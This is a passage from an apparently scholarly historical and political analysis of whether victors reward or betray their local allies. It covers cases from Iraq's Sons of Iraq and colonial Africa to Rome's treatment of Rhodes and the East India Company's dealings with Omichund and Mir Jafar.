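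This was only partly a successor problem. Al-Maliki's government had made the commitment itself, but under pressure from the Americans, who wanted it much more. Papadimitriou thinks the men might well have got their places if American influence had lasted. There is some reason to doubt this, because hiring stopped two years before the last American troops left, and the United States could not get the promise kept even with tens of thousands of soldiers still in the country.

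The 100,000 armed men had little leverage, partly because they had no common command. The Americans had signed 779 separate agreements with local leaders, and US orders confined each group to a defensive role in its own sector. The orders also forbade coalition troops to give the groups weapons or ammunition. Meanwhile, the Iraqi security forces had grown by about 100,000 in 2007 alone.

The handover weakened the groups further. To prepare for it, the Americans and the Iraqi government jointly registered each man and gave the information to the Iraqi security forces, so the government now knew who the men were and where they served. American units had often given a local leader the whole payroll in cash to distribute. The Iraqi government refused to do this and paid the men directly. SIGIR's auditors would have had good reason to prefer direct payment, since some leaders had been keeping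 part of the money, but it left the leaders with less hold over their men. Pay also came late 58% of the time, and in June 2010 men in Anbar and Kirkuk were reportedly leaving their checkpoints because of it.

Fear of armed men may partly explain the results in Baghdad. About 50,000 of the Sons of Iraq lived in or around the capital, where they could do the government most harm, and 74% of them got jobs or offers. In the other eight provinces the figure was under 5%. However, Baghdad was also the first province the government took over, and most ministries are there, so convenience could explain the difference. About four in five of the Baghdad posts were civilian, which broke up the armed units by taking men away from their checkpoints and commanders.

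It is fairly clear that the government moved first. Soon after the handover, it cut resources to the groups and arrested many members on terrorism and weapons charges. It said that Al Qaeda in Iraq had infiltrated them, a claim Papadimitriou thinks cannot be dismissed entirely. The Sunni uprisings and open fighting with government forces came about four years later, in 2013. A historian who began with the uprisings would see a government fighting rebels and could easily miss the promise it had broken earlier.

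### Revolts by the English earls and Wu Sangui

The order of events is harder to establish in England after 1066. Three English earls submitted to William of Normandy and kept lands and armed followers of their own. They were collaborators only in a loose sense, because they submitted only after he had won at Hastings. Still, their submission spared him a campaign in the midlands and the north, and he let them keep their titles in return.

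Edwin, earl of Mercia, and his brother Morcar, earl of Northumbria, soon had grounds for complaint. In 1067 William took both men with him to Normandy, which kept them from raising an army in England while he was away, and he gave part of Northumbria to someone else. The monk Orderic Vitalis, writing decades later, claimed that William had promised Edwin one of his daughters and then refused her on the advice of his Norman followers. The brothers rebelled in 1068 but gave in without a battle after William marched into Mercia and built a castle at Warwick. He pardoned them. In 1071 they fled his court. The chronicler John of Worcester wrote that they left because William meant to imprison them. Edwin's own men killed him. Morcar joined the rebels at Ely, surrendered, and spent most of the rest of his life in prison.

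If the chroniclers are right, the king broke his word before the first revolt and threatened the brothers before the second. But Orderic spent his childhood near Shrewsbury, in Edwin's old earldom, and may have heard a version that favoured Edwin. A Norman could have replied that the brothers had backed a rival for the throne in 1066 and were only waiting for another chance. Each side had reason to expect the other to strike, so knowing who struck first does little to establish who was to blame.

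William treated the third earl, Waltheof, very differently after two revolts. In 1069 Waltheof joined a Danish fleet and northern rebels in an attack on York. When he submitted in 1070, William gave him back his lands, married him to his niece Judith and later made him earl of Northumbria. In 1075 two other earls drew Waltheof into a plot. He seems to have done no fighting, and he confessed and asked for mercy, but William had him beheaded in 1076. William had rewarded Waltheof after the revolt in which he was far more dangerous. By 1076 the north was devastated and full of castles, and William no longer had to reward anyone there for submitting.

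Domesday Book, William's survey of 1086, records who held England's land twenty years after the conquest. No English earl was left. By the usual count, only two Englishmen, Thurkill of Arden and Colswein of Lincoln, still held great estates directly from the king. Neither had been an earl, and Thurkill seems to have kept his land partly by staying out of the revolts. Disarming would probably not have saved Edwin, since thousands of lesser landholders without armies also lost their estates. At most, having troops hastened the earls' fall.

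Wu Sangui, the Ming general who let the Manchu armies of the Qing through the Great Wall at Shanhai Pass in 1644, kept his army much longer. He then hunted down the last Ming claimant for the Qing, who rewarded him with a princely title and control of Yunnan, in the far south-west, where he kept a large army at the court's expense. In 1673 another prince with his own army asked to retire, and Wu, apparently to test the court, offered to give up his post too. The young Kangxi emperor accepted, which meant Wu would lose his army, reportedly reasoning that Wu would rebel sooner or later anyway. Wu rebelled within months, and the court soon executed his son, who lived in Beijing and had married an imperial princess. Wu died in 1678, but the Qing needed until 1681 to finish the war. Five years after joining the Qing, Wu had been among the best-rewarded collaborators, but within fifty years his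 family had been destroyed.

### What disarmament changes

Most harkis could not use their weapons to bargain because French units disarmed them in 1962, around the time of the March ceasefire and before Algeria became independent in July. The ceasefire agreement ruled out reprisals for acts committed during the war, but France kept no means of enforcing it inside Algeria and did not use the troops it still had there to protect the harkis. French ministers also ordered officers not to bring auxiliaries to France outside official channels, though some officers did so anyway. Estimates of how many harkis died in the killings that followed run from about 10,000 to 150,000, while France suffered almost no harm from abandoning them. Had they kept their weapons, the harkis could hardly have defeated the new Algerian state, but more of them might have reached the ports.

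Most of the militias that dissolved in Bolte and colleagues' data were not betrayed. Disarming seems most dangerous when the victor still owes the ally its reward, as in Iraq, or when the ally's enemies are about to take over, as in Algeria. Even when betrayal follows disarmament, disarmament may not be the cause. A victor who has already decided to drop an ally has good reason to take its weapons first, so the order to disarm may be the first visible sign of that decision.

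The number of soldiers an ally has is a poor guide to whether it will be rewarded. The Sons of Iraq had about ten times as many men as Kadyrov did before 2022 and got far less. Having a single commander with a secure home territory seems to matter more. The victor's other commitments matter too. William pardoned Waltheof while the north was still unsettled and executed him once it was quiet. Turkey went after Hezbollah in earnest when the PKK stopped fighting.

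Greater military strength can also make an ally less safe. Kadyrov can make a war in Chechnya difficult for Moscow but cannot threaten the government there. Wu's army could march on Beijing, and tens of thousands of the Sons of Iraq lived in the capital of a government that feared a return of Sunni rule. Perhaps an ally is safest when it is hard to remove from its own territory but no threat beyond it. This idea comes from the same few cases it explains, so it needs testing on others. The Yamadayevs already count against it, because they posed no threat to Moscow either but fell to a stronger neighbour.

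An ally asked to disarm usually cannot tell whether the victor will keep its promises. It can test this by asking for the promised land, posts or passage abroad before it hands over its weapons. A victor who refuses then would probably not have provided them later.

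## Allies who stayed useful, and allies whose task was finished

Turkey kept paying the Village Guards after the 1999 ceasefire partly because the PKK might return. Most wars end, though, and the victor then no longer needs an ally who can only fight, scout or carry supplies. An ally who collects taxes, settles disputes or finds labourers is in a better position, because the victor needs these services every year.

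If usefulness explains rewards, victors should have dropped their scouts but kept their tax collectors until their own officials could do the work. Colonial Africa allows a larger test than Chechnya or Iraq, because Britain and France each took over dozens of kingdoms and treated them differently.

### African kings under British and French rule

*Continuity or Change* (Müller-Crepon, 2020) uses an encyclopaedia of African rulers to trace the royal lines of states that Britain or France colonised. Its appendix lists about 120 states, roughly two-thirds of them British, with the year each was colonised and the year its royal line ended or the colony became independent. About seven in ten royal lines under French rule ended before independence, twice the share under British rule.

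The gap stayed between 25 and 32 percentage points when Müller-Crepon controlled for population, distance from the coast, climate, farming and other factors that might have made kingdoms in British territory easier to preserve. It was no smaller when he compared states on either side of the borders that run inland from the West African coast, where the colonisers' race for the interior largely decided which power took which territory. The result depends partly on Nigeria, which supplied 42% of the states. Without Nigeria, and with every control included, the gap is still in Britain's favour but could be due to chance.

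The list has some errors. It gives 1953 as the end of Adamawa's line, although the ruler who took office that year reigned until 2010, and 1960 as the end of Madagascar's monarchy, although France exiled the last queen in 1897. Correcting these two errors would widen the gap.

Müller-Crepon gives several reasons for the difference. The French had more administrators, a fairly uniform plan of government, and a republican ideology that left little room for kings. The larger staff fits the usefulness explanation, since a government with plenty of its own officials has less need of a king. The ideology has more to do with what France wanted. Comparing the two empires cannot separate the effects of staffing and ideology, because France differed from Britain in both.

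Distance from a colonial fort is a better measure of how much colonisers needed local rulers, because it varies within each empire. *The Historical Processes of Colonization and State Development* (Wieland 2022) combines fort locations with the histories of more than 100 West African states. Colonisers were more likely to destroy the states near their forts. In the hinterland, where they had few soldiers, replacing a ruler was difficult and expensive, so they tended to govern through him. This pattern is consistent with rulers surviving because colonisers needed them. It is not conclusive, because kings near the coast were also more likely to compete with European merchants. In 1887, for example, the British exiled Jaja of Opobo for obstructing their trade in the Niger Delta.

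The survival of a royal line is weak evidence of how the coloniser treated a particular king. When the British took Sokoto in 1903, they drove out the caliph, killed him a few months later and put a relative on the throne. In the list, the line still lasts until 1960. Across the whole sample, about 35% of rulers lost power in the first year of British colonisation and almost half in the first year of French colonisation, against about 10% in an ordinary year. Most of the difference between the empires arose because France tended to end whole lines. Once Müller-Crepon allowed for that, British rule was not significantly safer for individual rulers.

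The list includes kings who fought the colonisers as well as kings who helped them, so it measures whether colonisers kept useful institutions rather than whether they repaid their allies. A king could reasonably expect his office to survive under the British even if he himself was removed from it.

### What a centralised kingdom could offer

In *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011), Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues argue that a dominant power delegates more governing to a weaker one when the weaker one is already more centralised, other things being equal. A king with a treasury, a court and a chief in every county can carry out one order across a whole province, whereas self-governing villages have no central ruler to receive it. They tested the idea on colonial empires and on relations between national governments and their regions today.

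Müller-Crepon's local records from eight British colonies are consistent with this. In a summary for the African Economic History Network, he writes that places that were already centralised, such as Buganda and the Fulani emirates of northern Nigeria, had larger districts, fewer British administrators, bigger budgets in their own treasuries, and higher-ranked chiefs. French colonies show no such pattern, and on some measures show the reverse. Existing institutions therefore seem to have protected rulers only where the victor wanted to use them, a condition that is easy to miss in Gerring's formula.

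In south-eastern Nigeria, where the British found no kings, they appointed local men as chiefs by giving them a warrant, a document that made them judges and labour recruiters for the government. These "warrant chiefs" owed almost all their power to the warrant. In late 1929 thousands of women, fearing a new tax, attacked the chiefs' courts, and colonial forces killed about 50 of the women. The government then replaced the system with councils closer to local custom. The warrant chiefs had remained useful, but their unpopularity had made them a liability, and withdrawing a warrant was far easier than removing an emir.

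Naseemullah and Staniland's *Indirect Rule and Varieties of Governance* (2016) objects that Gerring and colleagues rely heavily on national measures and treat all indirect rule as one thing. In British India, a prince who ran his own state had a very different position from that of a tribal leader who shared authority with a British-paid militia, or a landlord who controlled a district that the law treated as fully governed. One chief commissioner in Punjab administered both ordinary districts and tribal areas, under different arrangements. Naseemullah and Staniland think officials weighed the costs of each arrangement. In 1920 the governor of the North-West Frontier Province questioned the price of a tribal militia and said he was "averse to giving a penny more than is absolutely necessary".

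An ally who provides a service every year also expects payment every year. The governor needed the militia but still looked for a way to pay it less.

### When rulers learn the chief's job

Suppose the invader who took Maren taxes it through the town's headman, and the town owes 100 a year. The invader's own clerks don't know who owns which field, so they would collect only 60, at a cost of 5, leaving him 55. The headman collects 90, but the invader lets him keep 20 so that he has no reason to take bribes and hide his neighbours' harvests. That leaves the invader 70, so the headman stays. Ten years later the clerks have read the headman's records and can collect 85, or 80 after costs. The headman's job is now at risk, even though he has always done it well.

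*On the Origins of Direct Rule* (Henn, Marchais and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this reasoning, taken from the economist Jean Tirole, to explain how armed groups govern villages in eastern Congo. In 2015, researchers visited 106 villages in North Kivu province and reconstructed each village's history since 1990. They identified 249 periods in which one of 41 armed groups, including the Congolese army, controlled a village for at least a month. The periods lasted about four years on average. The researchers also collected information on 306 village chiefs, going back to 1950.

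Armed groups with complete military control still left much of the work of governing to chiefs. At the start of a group's rule, the chief organised collection of the head tax in 68% of cases and judged disputes in 23%. In a quarter of cases, he held meetings to persuade villagers to accept the group.

Henn and colleagues then asked whether stronger chiefs got more of this work. They built an index of each chief's power from more than twenty measures, such as whether he had inherited the post according to custom, how well he managed people, and whether villagers believed he could control the rain or protect them from theft. Groups delegated more to powerful chiefs, especially judging disputes and running the village. The estimate based on villagers' opinions is rough (0.44 on the researchers' scale, standard error 0.24). It is larger and clearer (1.00, standard error 0.31) when the researchers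 predict a chief's power from plainer facts, such as his family ties and customary ownership of the land.

Groups also delegated more to chiefs who shared the villagers' ethnicity and less to chiefs who shared the group's. Governments, by contrast, were more willing to dissolve allied militias whose ethnicity differed from their own. Ethnic difference makes an armed ally look dangerous, but it may make a village chief look useful because he can speak to people who would not listen to the group.

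The longer a group ruled, the smaller the chief's role became. The researchers compared each group with itself in the same village in earlier years, so lasting differences between groups cannot explain the change. The groups took over judging disputes. Chiefs held fewer and fewer meetings on the groups' behalf, presumably because by then villagers had either accepted the group or were never going to.

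In taxation, by contrast, the chiefs kept collecting the head tax, and their role in it grew slightly, while the groups added tolls, market fees and forced loans that they collected themselves. Because the chiefs lost their courts but kept the tax work, the groups had not simply replaced them, though Henn and colleagues' description of this as a move towards direct rule is fair overall.

The researchers infer learning from the timing instead of measuring it directly, and other causes would produce the same pattern. A group might take over the courts because it feels more secure, or because the chief's meetings have won people over. The findings also depend on what villagers remembered in 2015, and the sample includes only villages with a mine or a cash crop, where learning to govern was most worthwhile.

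The type of ruler also mattered. The percentages in the table are shares of the periods of control, and the figures for tax and disputes are for the first year.

| | Local militias | Foreign-backed or foreign groups | Congolese army and police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods of control | 73 | 118 | 47 |
| Average length in years | 2.6 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Chief organised the head tax | 81% | 82% | 19% |
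| Chief judged disputes | 21% | 13% | 45% |
| Chief administered the village | 16% | 10% | 77% |
| Chief held political power | 14% | 6% | 69% |

The army and police stayed longest but left chiefs with by far the most authority, which doesn't fit well with the idea that time alone pushes rulers to govern directly. The chiefs probably kept this authority because the army and police levied few taxes in the villages (they collected a head tax in only 17% of cases) and so had less to gain from learning to run them.

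These chiefs were collaborators only in a weak sense, since many had no choice. But their experience shows how an ally valued for his knowledge can help the victor manage without him, through the records he keeps and the introductions he makes. Something similar happened to the Sons of Iraq when joint registration gave the Iraqi government their names and posts. A chief's ancestry and his reputation for controlling the rain are harder to copy.

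### The Ilchinhoe and the Korean aristocrats

The Ilchinhoe, or Advance in Unity Society, was a mass movement founded in Korea in 1904. Its members carried supplies and worked on railways for Japan during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905. After the war, Japan made Korea a protectorate, and in 1907 it forced Emperor Kojong from the throne. The Ilchinhoe's leaders were among his most vocal opponents. In December 1909 they petitioned for a union of the two countries. Japan annexed Korea in August 1910 and dissolved the Ilchinhoe in September.

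Aristocrats who had helped Japan did much better than the Ilchinhoe. Yi Wan-yong, the prime minister who signed the annexation treaty, became a count and later a marquis. Japan offered titles to 76 Koreans, including Yi, and a few refused. The Ilchinhoe reportedly received about 150,000 yen to disband, a small sum for a movement that had claimed hundreds of thousands of members.

According to Moon's *Populist Collaborators* (2013), the Ilchinhoe wanted rights for ordinary people in return for its help. It claimed to defend their lives and property, and it tried to take control of local tax administration and overturn officials' power over them. It was willing to give up the monarchy's independence to secure those rights. Both the Japanese and the Korean elite disliked this activism.

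Reviewing the book in *New Turning Point of Ilchinhoe 一進会 Studies* (Suh, 2016), Young Hee Suh is more sceptical about the members' motives, citing cases in which they used tenants' complaints to take the supervisors' jobs for themselves. But she also shows that Japan had tolerated the movement because the Ilchinhoe refused to pay taxes to the royal household while the Japanese authorities were trying to cut off the emperor's money. After August 1910 the taxes and the officials were Japan's, and a movement used to defying both had become a problem.

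The aristocrats suited Japan better because it wanted a treaty that looked legal, and only the Korean government could sign one. Japan also wanted the landed families to stay quiet, and Yi Wan-yong and his peers had a social standing that the Ilchinhoe's mostly low-born members lacked. Titles and pensions were a smaller concession than the share in governing that the Ilchinhoe was asking for. The movement was also getting weaker. Suh notes that many provincial members left after the petition, so by 1910 Japan risked little by closing it.

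The Ilchinhoe had in effect offered to remain useful by running local taxes, which is ongoing work, but Japan had its own officials and military police to do it. Offering continued service protects an ally only if the victor would struggle to get that service elsewhere.

Usefulness does not explain the aristocrats' rewards very well either. Japan put Yi Wan-yong and others on an advisory council that hardly met during its first decade. Their main service after 1910 was to give the new government some appearance of Korean consent, and Japan may have rewarded them largely because they cost so little.

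The comparison between the two groups has other weaknesses. Japan closed other Korean political organisations in the same month, so the ban was not aimed only at the Ilchinhoe. Japan's cabinet had also approved annexation in July 1909, five months before the Ilchinhoe's petition, which suggests that Japan did not owe the movement much for it. The movement's leaders also fared differently. Song Pyong-jun, a man of low birth and Yi Wan-yong's rival, became a viscount. Yi Yong-gu, who led the movement and believed in a partnership of Asian peoples, died in Japan in 1912, reportedly feeling cheated. It is reasonable to count the organisation and most of its members as discarded, but not Song.

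### Buganda and the 1900 Agreement

In the kingdom of Buganda, in what is now Uganda, the British rewarded their allies with land. A Protestant party of chiefs had sided with them during the kingdom's religious wars of the early 1890s. When King Mwanga rebelled in 1897, the leading chiefs took the British side. The British replaced Mwanga with his infant son, Daudi Chwa, and governed with three chiefs as regents. The most important was Apolo Kagwa, chief minister since 1889.

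The Uganda Agreement of 1900 set aside about 8,000 square miles, roughly two-fifths of Buganda's estimated area, for a thousand chiefs and landowners. Each county chief received eight square miles of his own and the use of eight more while he held office. Previously a chief had held land only as long as the king allowed, but now he could leave it to his children. The chiefs also kept their council and courts, and collected the new taxes for the British.

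Britain's agreement with Buganda openly depended on the kingdom's usefulness. Under one article, Britain would no longer consider itself bound if Buganda fell too far short in its taxes without good reason, or if its king, chiefs or people turned disloyal. Few collaborators have had the condition spelled out so clearly. The chiefs therefore had a strong reason to collect the tax and knew what they had to do to keep their land.

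The neighbouring kingdom of Bunyoro fought the British for most of the 1890s. The British exiled its king and gave some of its territory to Buganda, whose armies had helped to defeat it. Baganda chiefs went to govern parts of the rest. Both kingdoms' royal lines lasted until independence in 1962, but Buganda gained far more land and office by helping the British than Bunyoro did by resisting them.

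The other comparison is with Semei Kakungulu, a general from Buganda who conquered much of eastern Uganda for the British with his own followers, mostly between 1899 and 1901. He seems to have hoped to rule it as a king. In 1902 the British took over his administration and left him with an estate of about twenty square miles. They later made him head of a council in Busoga, also in the east, and removed him in 1913. Kagwa also came from Buganda and served the British in the same years, but he ran an established government that they could not easily replace. Kakungulu had conquered a region without such a government, and once he had set up an administration there, British officials could take it over. His result counts as mixed, since he ended up with more land than most chiefs.

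Much of the chiefs' reward came from ordinary people. Peasants became tenants of the new landowners, and many clan heads lost ancestral land. By the 1920s this was a problem for the British too, because high rents discouraged peasants from growing cotton for export. A 1927 law capped the rents and protected tenants from eviction. Officials had also begun to prefer younger, better-schooled chiefs who followed instructions. They forced Kagwa out in 1926, after 37 years as chief minister, following a quarrel that began over who could issue beer permits. As in Congo, the allies became less useful as the rulers' own capacity grew, but the decline took a generation and the chiefs' families kept their land.

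The British still treated the kingdom as negotiable. In 1953 the governor exiled Daudi Chwa's son, King Mutesa II, who was resisting plans for a single Ugandan state. After protests in Buganda, Britain let him return in 1955. At independence in 1962 Buganda kept its king and considerable self-government, and a year later Mutesa became Uganda's ceremonial president. The fifty-year score is therefore plainly a reward. But in 1966 Milton Obote, the former prime minister who had just taken the presidency from Mutesa, sent the army to storm the palace, and the next year he abolished the kingdoms. His government had not made the promise of 1900 and did not need Buganda's chiefs to collect its taxes.

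Naseemullah and Staniland found a similar break in South Asia. Arrangements that let princes run their own states did not outlast British rule, while looser forms of shared control on the frontiers did. The new governments had reason to keep local strongmen in remote places, where direct rule would have been expensive. A semi-independent kingdom around the national capital, like Buganda, was harder to ignore.

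### The Chiricahua scouts

The Chiricahua Apache scouts had a task with a clear end. In May 1885 Geronimo left the reservation in Arizona with more than a hundred other Chiricahuas. General George Crook believed that only Apaches could find Apaches in the mountains of northern Mexico, so he enlisted many as scouts, including Chiricahuas who had stayed behind. The scouts found Geronimo's camp in January 1886. He agreed in March to surrender, then fled again with fewer than forty people.

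The government in Washington had meanwhile rejected the terms Crook had offered, and he asked to be relieved. His successor, General Nelson Miles, distrusted the scouts and relied on about 5,000 regular soldiers, who chased the group all summer without catching it. Miles finally sent an officer and two Chiricahua men, Kayitah and Martine, to talk to Geronimo. The two Chiricahua went up to the camp first, and Geronimo surrendered on 4 September 1886.

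Within days the army put Kayitah and Martine on a train to Florida with the people they had persuaded to surrender. It also deported nearly 400 Chiricahuas who had been living peacefully on the reservation, including most of the men who had served as scouts. Chato, a former raider who had become one of Crook's most trusted sergeants, went to Washington with a delegation that summer and received a medal, but the army arrested him on the way home. Roughly a quarter of the prisoners died within about three years. The government moved the survivors to Alabama and then to Oklahoma, and did not release them until 1913 and 1914.

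The scouts' particular skill, finding other Chiricahuas, lost its value on the day the last holdouts surrendered. It also gave Miles reason to worry, since men who knew every hiding place in the mountains could use them too. By then Crook, who had recruited the scouts and wanted them treated fairly, was no longer in command.

The army did not treat all its Apache scouts this way. White Mountain and other Western Apache men had tracked the same people for the same generals, but they stayed in Arizona, where the army employed Apache scouts until 1947. The Western Apaches could still help to police the region, but the government also deported Chiricahua women and children, who had never worked for the army. This suggests that it cared more about which people the scouts belonged to than about what they could do. Settlers in Arizona had demanded the removal of the Chiricahuas for years, partly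 because they wanted land. The scouts' usefulness probably only delayed a decision that had little to do with them.

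## Rivals of the victor and rivals of the ally

The US Army could deport its Chiricahua scouts partly because it still had Western Apache scouts. An ally is easier to drop when the victor has a substitute, meaning another local group that can do the same job. A rival of the victor should have the opposite effect, because the victor has a reason to satisfy an ally that could defect to a competing king.

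Maren's archers raised the invader's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. With those odds, he gains if the tax exemption costs him less than about 33, and Maren gains if it is worth more than 5. If only Maren has archers, it can hold out for close to 33. If the next town has equally good archers, the two will undercut each other until the price falls towards 5.

That explains only what the invader promises. Whether he keeps his promise depends on which rivals remain after he wins. Suppose a second king rules across the river, and Maren would open its gates to that king if the invader cheated it. The invader would then lose 15, so he will keep a promise that requires him to give up 10. If he goes on to beat the second king as well, he can break the promise and collect the tax.

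A hostile neighbour can also harm an ally, as when the invader feared that an armed Maren would join his enemy. He should treat the town well if he expects it to change sides only when cheated, but he gains little from generosity if it might change sides anyway.

### Rhodes and Pergamon before and after Macedon fell

Around 190 BC Rome defeated the Seleucid king Antiochus III with the help of the island republic of Rhodes and of Eumenes II, king of Pergamon in what is now western Turkey. Under the peace of 188 BC Antiochus gave up most of Asia Minor, and Rome kept none of it. Rhodes received Lycia and most of Caria, on the mainland facing the island. Eumenes received most of the rest, far more territory than he had held before. The Roman army then went home. Macedon, which Rome had beaten in 197 BC but not destroyed, was recovering, and Antiochus still ruled a large kingdom from Syria, so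 Rome had good reason to want strong allies in the Aegean.

For the next twenty years the Senate tolerated much from Rhodes. In about 178 BC Rhodian ships carried a Seleucid princess to Macedon to marry its new king, Perseus. The Senate responded by ruling that Rome had given the Lycians to Rhodes as allies, not subjects. The ruling annoyed the Rhodians, but they kept Lycia. In 169 BC, two years into Rome's war with Perseus, the Senate still let Rhodes buy a large shipment of Sicilian grain.

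The Romans destroyed Perseus's army at Pydna in June 168 BC and then abolished the Macedonian monarchy. Within weeks of the battle, a Roman envoy ordered the Seleucid king to leave Egypt, and the king complied. No state in the eastern Mediterranean could now protect an ally against Rome.

The Senate declared the Lycians and Carians free. It also made Rhodes give up Caunus and Stratonicea, two mainland towns that Rhodes had not received from Rome, so Rome took away more than it had given. It then gave Athens the island of Delos on condition that merchants pay no harbour duties, and much of the trade that had passed through Rhodes moved there.

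The surviving figures come from the Greek historian Polybius, who attributes them to a Rhodian envoy addressing the Senate a few years later. The envoy said that Caunus and Stratonicea had yielded 120 talents a year and that harbour dues had fallen from 1,000,000 drachmae a year to 150,000. Theodor Mommsen's nineteenth-century history of Rome, reproduced on the website Ellopos, repeats these figures but applies the 120 talents to all the lost mainland possessions. At 6,000 drachmae to the talent, the two towns had brought in 720,000 drachmae a year, so Rhodes lost rather more income from the free port on Delos than from the loss of the towns. Its income from the towns and the harbour together fell by about 91%. The envoy was asking for better treatment and had every reason to make the losses sound large, and nobody can check his numbers.

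Rome treated Pergamon less harshly than Rhodes. Eumenes had sent troops against Perseus, and his brother Attalus had fought at Pydna. When Attalus came to Rome as an envoy, some senators encouraged him to ask for part of Eumenes's kingdom, which would have given Rome a second, more grateful king there. Eumenes's doctor talked him out of it. Eumenes then set out for Rome himself. The Senate, which had just warmly welcomed the king of neighbouring Bithynia, decreed that no king might visit, and an official turned Eumenes back at Brundisium. But he kept his kingdom, and his family ruled it until 133 BC. Pergamon therefore still counts as rewarded after fifty years, whereas Rhodes had lost its gains after about twenty.

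Rome's stated complaint was that Rhodes had tried to mediate between Rome and Perseus. In the harshest version, summarised in a translator's note to Gellius's *Noctes Atticae* (1927), Rhodian envoys declared in 169 BC that the war was ruining their trade and that they were inclined to fight whichever side refused to make peace. In Polybius's much milder version, the envoys were heard only after news of Pydna had reached Rome, and they hastily turned their offer of mediation into congratulations. Polybius also wrote that a Roman consul had privately suggested the mediation, and he suspected the suggestion was a trap.

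The Senate had a fair point. Rhodes had said nothing while Perseus was ravaging Greek cities, but it called for peace when he was in trouble. Some speakers in the Rhodian assembly had argued for helping him, although the assembly took no official action.

Cato the Elder, who defended Rhodes in the Senate, made little effort to deny that the Rhodians had hoped Rome would not win outright. He said many other peoples had hoped the same, because they feared how Rome would behave "if there were no one of whom we stood in dread". But Rhodes had never publicly aided Perseus, and Cato argued that nobody should suffer for a wish. Aulus Gellius preserved much of the speech while answering a critic, Cicero's freedman Tiro, who thought a state could guard against a threatened injury before it happened. Cato's side won on the largest question, which was whether to declare war, as a praetor had proposed.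 Polybius describes the weeping envoys receiving only a stern rebuke, but Rhodes still lost the lands.

The quarrel over mediation helps to explain why Rhodes fared worse than Pergamon, though the Senate also suspected Eumenes of secret dealings with Perseus. It explains the size of the punishment less well. Rhodes had openly done Perseus a favour in 178 BC and suffered little for it, although Rome was at peace with him then and at war ten years later, which made the second offence graver. Macedon's fall seems to have removed a restraint on Rome, while the failed mediation gave Rome a motive to punish Rhodes in particular. Two other cases complicate this reading. Athens gained Delos after Macedon fell, so Rome still rewarded some allies when it had no rival left to fear. And in 196 BC Rome refused its Aetolian allies several towns that they claimed for helping to beat Macedon, although Antiochus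 was already moving troops into Europe. Rome misjudged or ignored the risk from this rival, and four years later the Aetolians invited him into Greece.

### Omichund and the false treaty

In Bengal in 1757, three parties helped the same victor, the East India Company, in the same plot but fared very differently. Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, had captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive recaptured it early the next year, and several powerful men at the nawab's court were soon plotting with the Company to depose Siraj.

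Historians disagree about who began the plot. In Arbuthnot's *Clive Establishes British Supremacy in India*, a lesser commander named Yar Latif Khan seems to have started it, on condition that he became nawab. Mir Jafar, the commander-in-chief, then offered his help on the same condition. In the National Army Museum's *Battle of Plassey*, Clive and a family of bankers made the offer to Mir Jafar. The historian Sushil Chaudhury, in The Daily Star's *The Road to Plassey*, argues from British records that the Company drove the plot and had to keep pressing the courtiers to stick to it. Clive had choices in all three accounts. Four days before the battle he was still unsure of Mir Jafar and told the Company's committee that he could ally with the Marathas, the raja of Birbhum or the wazir of Delhi instead.

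Omichund, a rich merchant, carried messages between the plotters and William Watts, the Company's agent at the capital, Murshidabad. He later demanded a share of the nawab's treasure and threatened to reveal the plot if the others refused. Clive's side drew up a real treaty on white paper that left Omichund out, and a false one on red paper that promised him two million rupees, or three million in some accounts. Admiral Watson, who commanded the fleet, would not sign the false treaty, so someone signed his name for him. About a week after the victory, Clive had a colleague tell Omichund that the red treaty was a trick and that he would get nothing.

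Watts or Khoja Petrus, an Armenian merchant who also worked as a go-between, could have carried the messages instead. Omichund's real hold on the Company was his knowledge of the plot. If he had told Siraj, Watts and Mir Jafar could have been killed, but the knowledge became worthless on the day Siraj lost. The Company therefore had to keep Omichund satisfied only until the battle, and a false promise did that at no cost. If he had asked for the money beforehand, or for a pledge held by someone the Company dared not cheat, he would have been harder to trick.

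Clive's defenders correctly note that Omichund extorted the promise, so his case is a poor comparison for allies who never threatened anyone. Arbuthnot admired Clive but still called his conduct a breach of faith "which it is impossible to justify". An early British historian's claim that the shock drove Omichund mad seems exaggerated, since Clive soon recommended him to the directors in London as still useful. Omichund died at the end of 1758.

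### Mir Jafar, deposed and restored

The Company kept its main promise to Mir Jafar. He held his troops back at the battle of Plassey on 23 June 1757, and within a week Clive had seated him on the throne. The Company then protected him for three years, and Chatterjee (2024), in *The Battle Of Plassey As A Revenge Tragedy*, points out that the other conspirators received no such protection.

Mir Jafar had agreed to a very high price. Arbuthnot lists £1.77 million in compensation for British losses and for other residents of Calcutta, and another £620,000 for the army, the navy and the members of the Company's council. Mir Jafar also promised to keep the French from resettling in Bengal, to hand their trading posts to the Company, and to pay for any British troops sent to help him. The French were the most obvious allies for a discontented nawab, so he had given up his best alternative to the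 British before he took the throne.

Mir Jafar, whom the British had helped make nawab of Bengal, fell behind on his payments to them because the treasury held much less than he and his fellow plotters had supposed. In 1759 a Dutch force from Java sailed up the Hooghly. The British suspected, but never proved, that he had encouraged it, and they destroyed it in November. After that no other European power in Bengal could help him. By the summer of 1760 Clive had gone home and Mir Jafar's son and heir was dead. In October the new governor, Henry Vansittart, replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave the Company the revenues of three districts.

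Mir Qasim was an almost perfect substitute for Mir Jafar. He belonged to the same family, could sign the same documents and seemed better able to pay. Mir Jafar had little left to threaten with, because he owed his soldiers months of wages and they had been close to mutiny. He gave up the throne and went to live in Calcutta under British protection.

The Company's servants also profited personally from installing a new nawab. A parliamentary committee later put the presents they took from him at about £1.24 million in 1757, £200,000 in 1760 and £500,000 in 1763. An official on the spot could make more money from a new ally than an old one, even if the Company gained nothing. Treating the victor as a single actor, as in most of the earlier cases, would hide part of the reason Mir Jafar fell.

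Mir Qasim was less compliant than the Company had hoped. He moved his court away from Murshidabad and trained an army on European lines. Company men had been abusing their exemption from internal customs duties to trade privately, so he abolished the duties for everyone, which ended their advantage. War followed in the summer of 1763, and the Company put Mir Jafar, whom Mir Qasim had replaced, back on the throne. Being able to reinstate a deposed ally may be one reason a victor keeps him alive.

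Mir Jafar died early in 1765. The Company recognised his son as nawab, then took over the collection of Bengal's revenue and gave the son a stipend of about 5.4 million rupees a year. By 1772 it had cut the stipend to 1.6 million for the next heirs. Mir Jafar counts as deposed if the outcome is scored in 1762, five years after Plassey. Fifty years after the battle, his descendants still had the title and a pension but no power, which is best recorded as mixed.

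### The Jagat Seths

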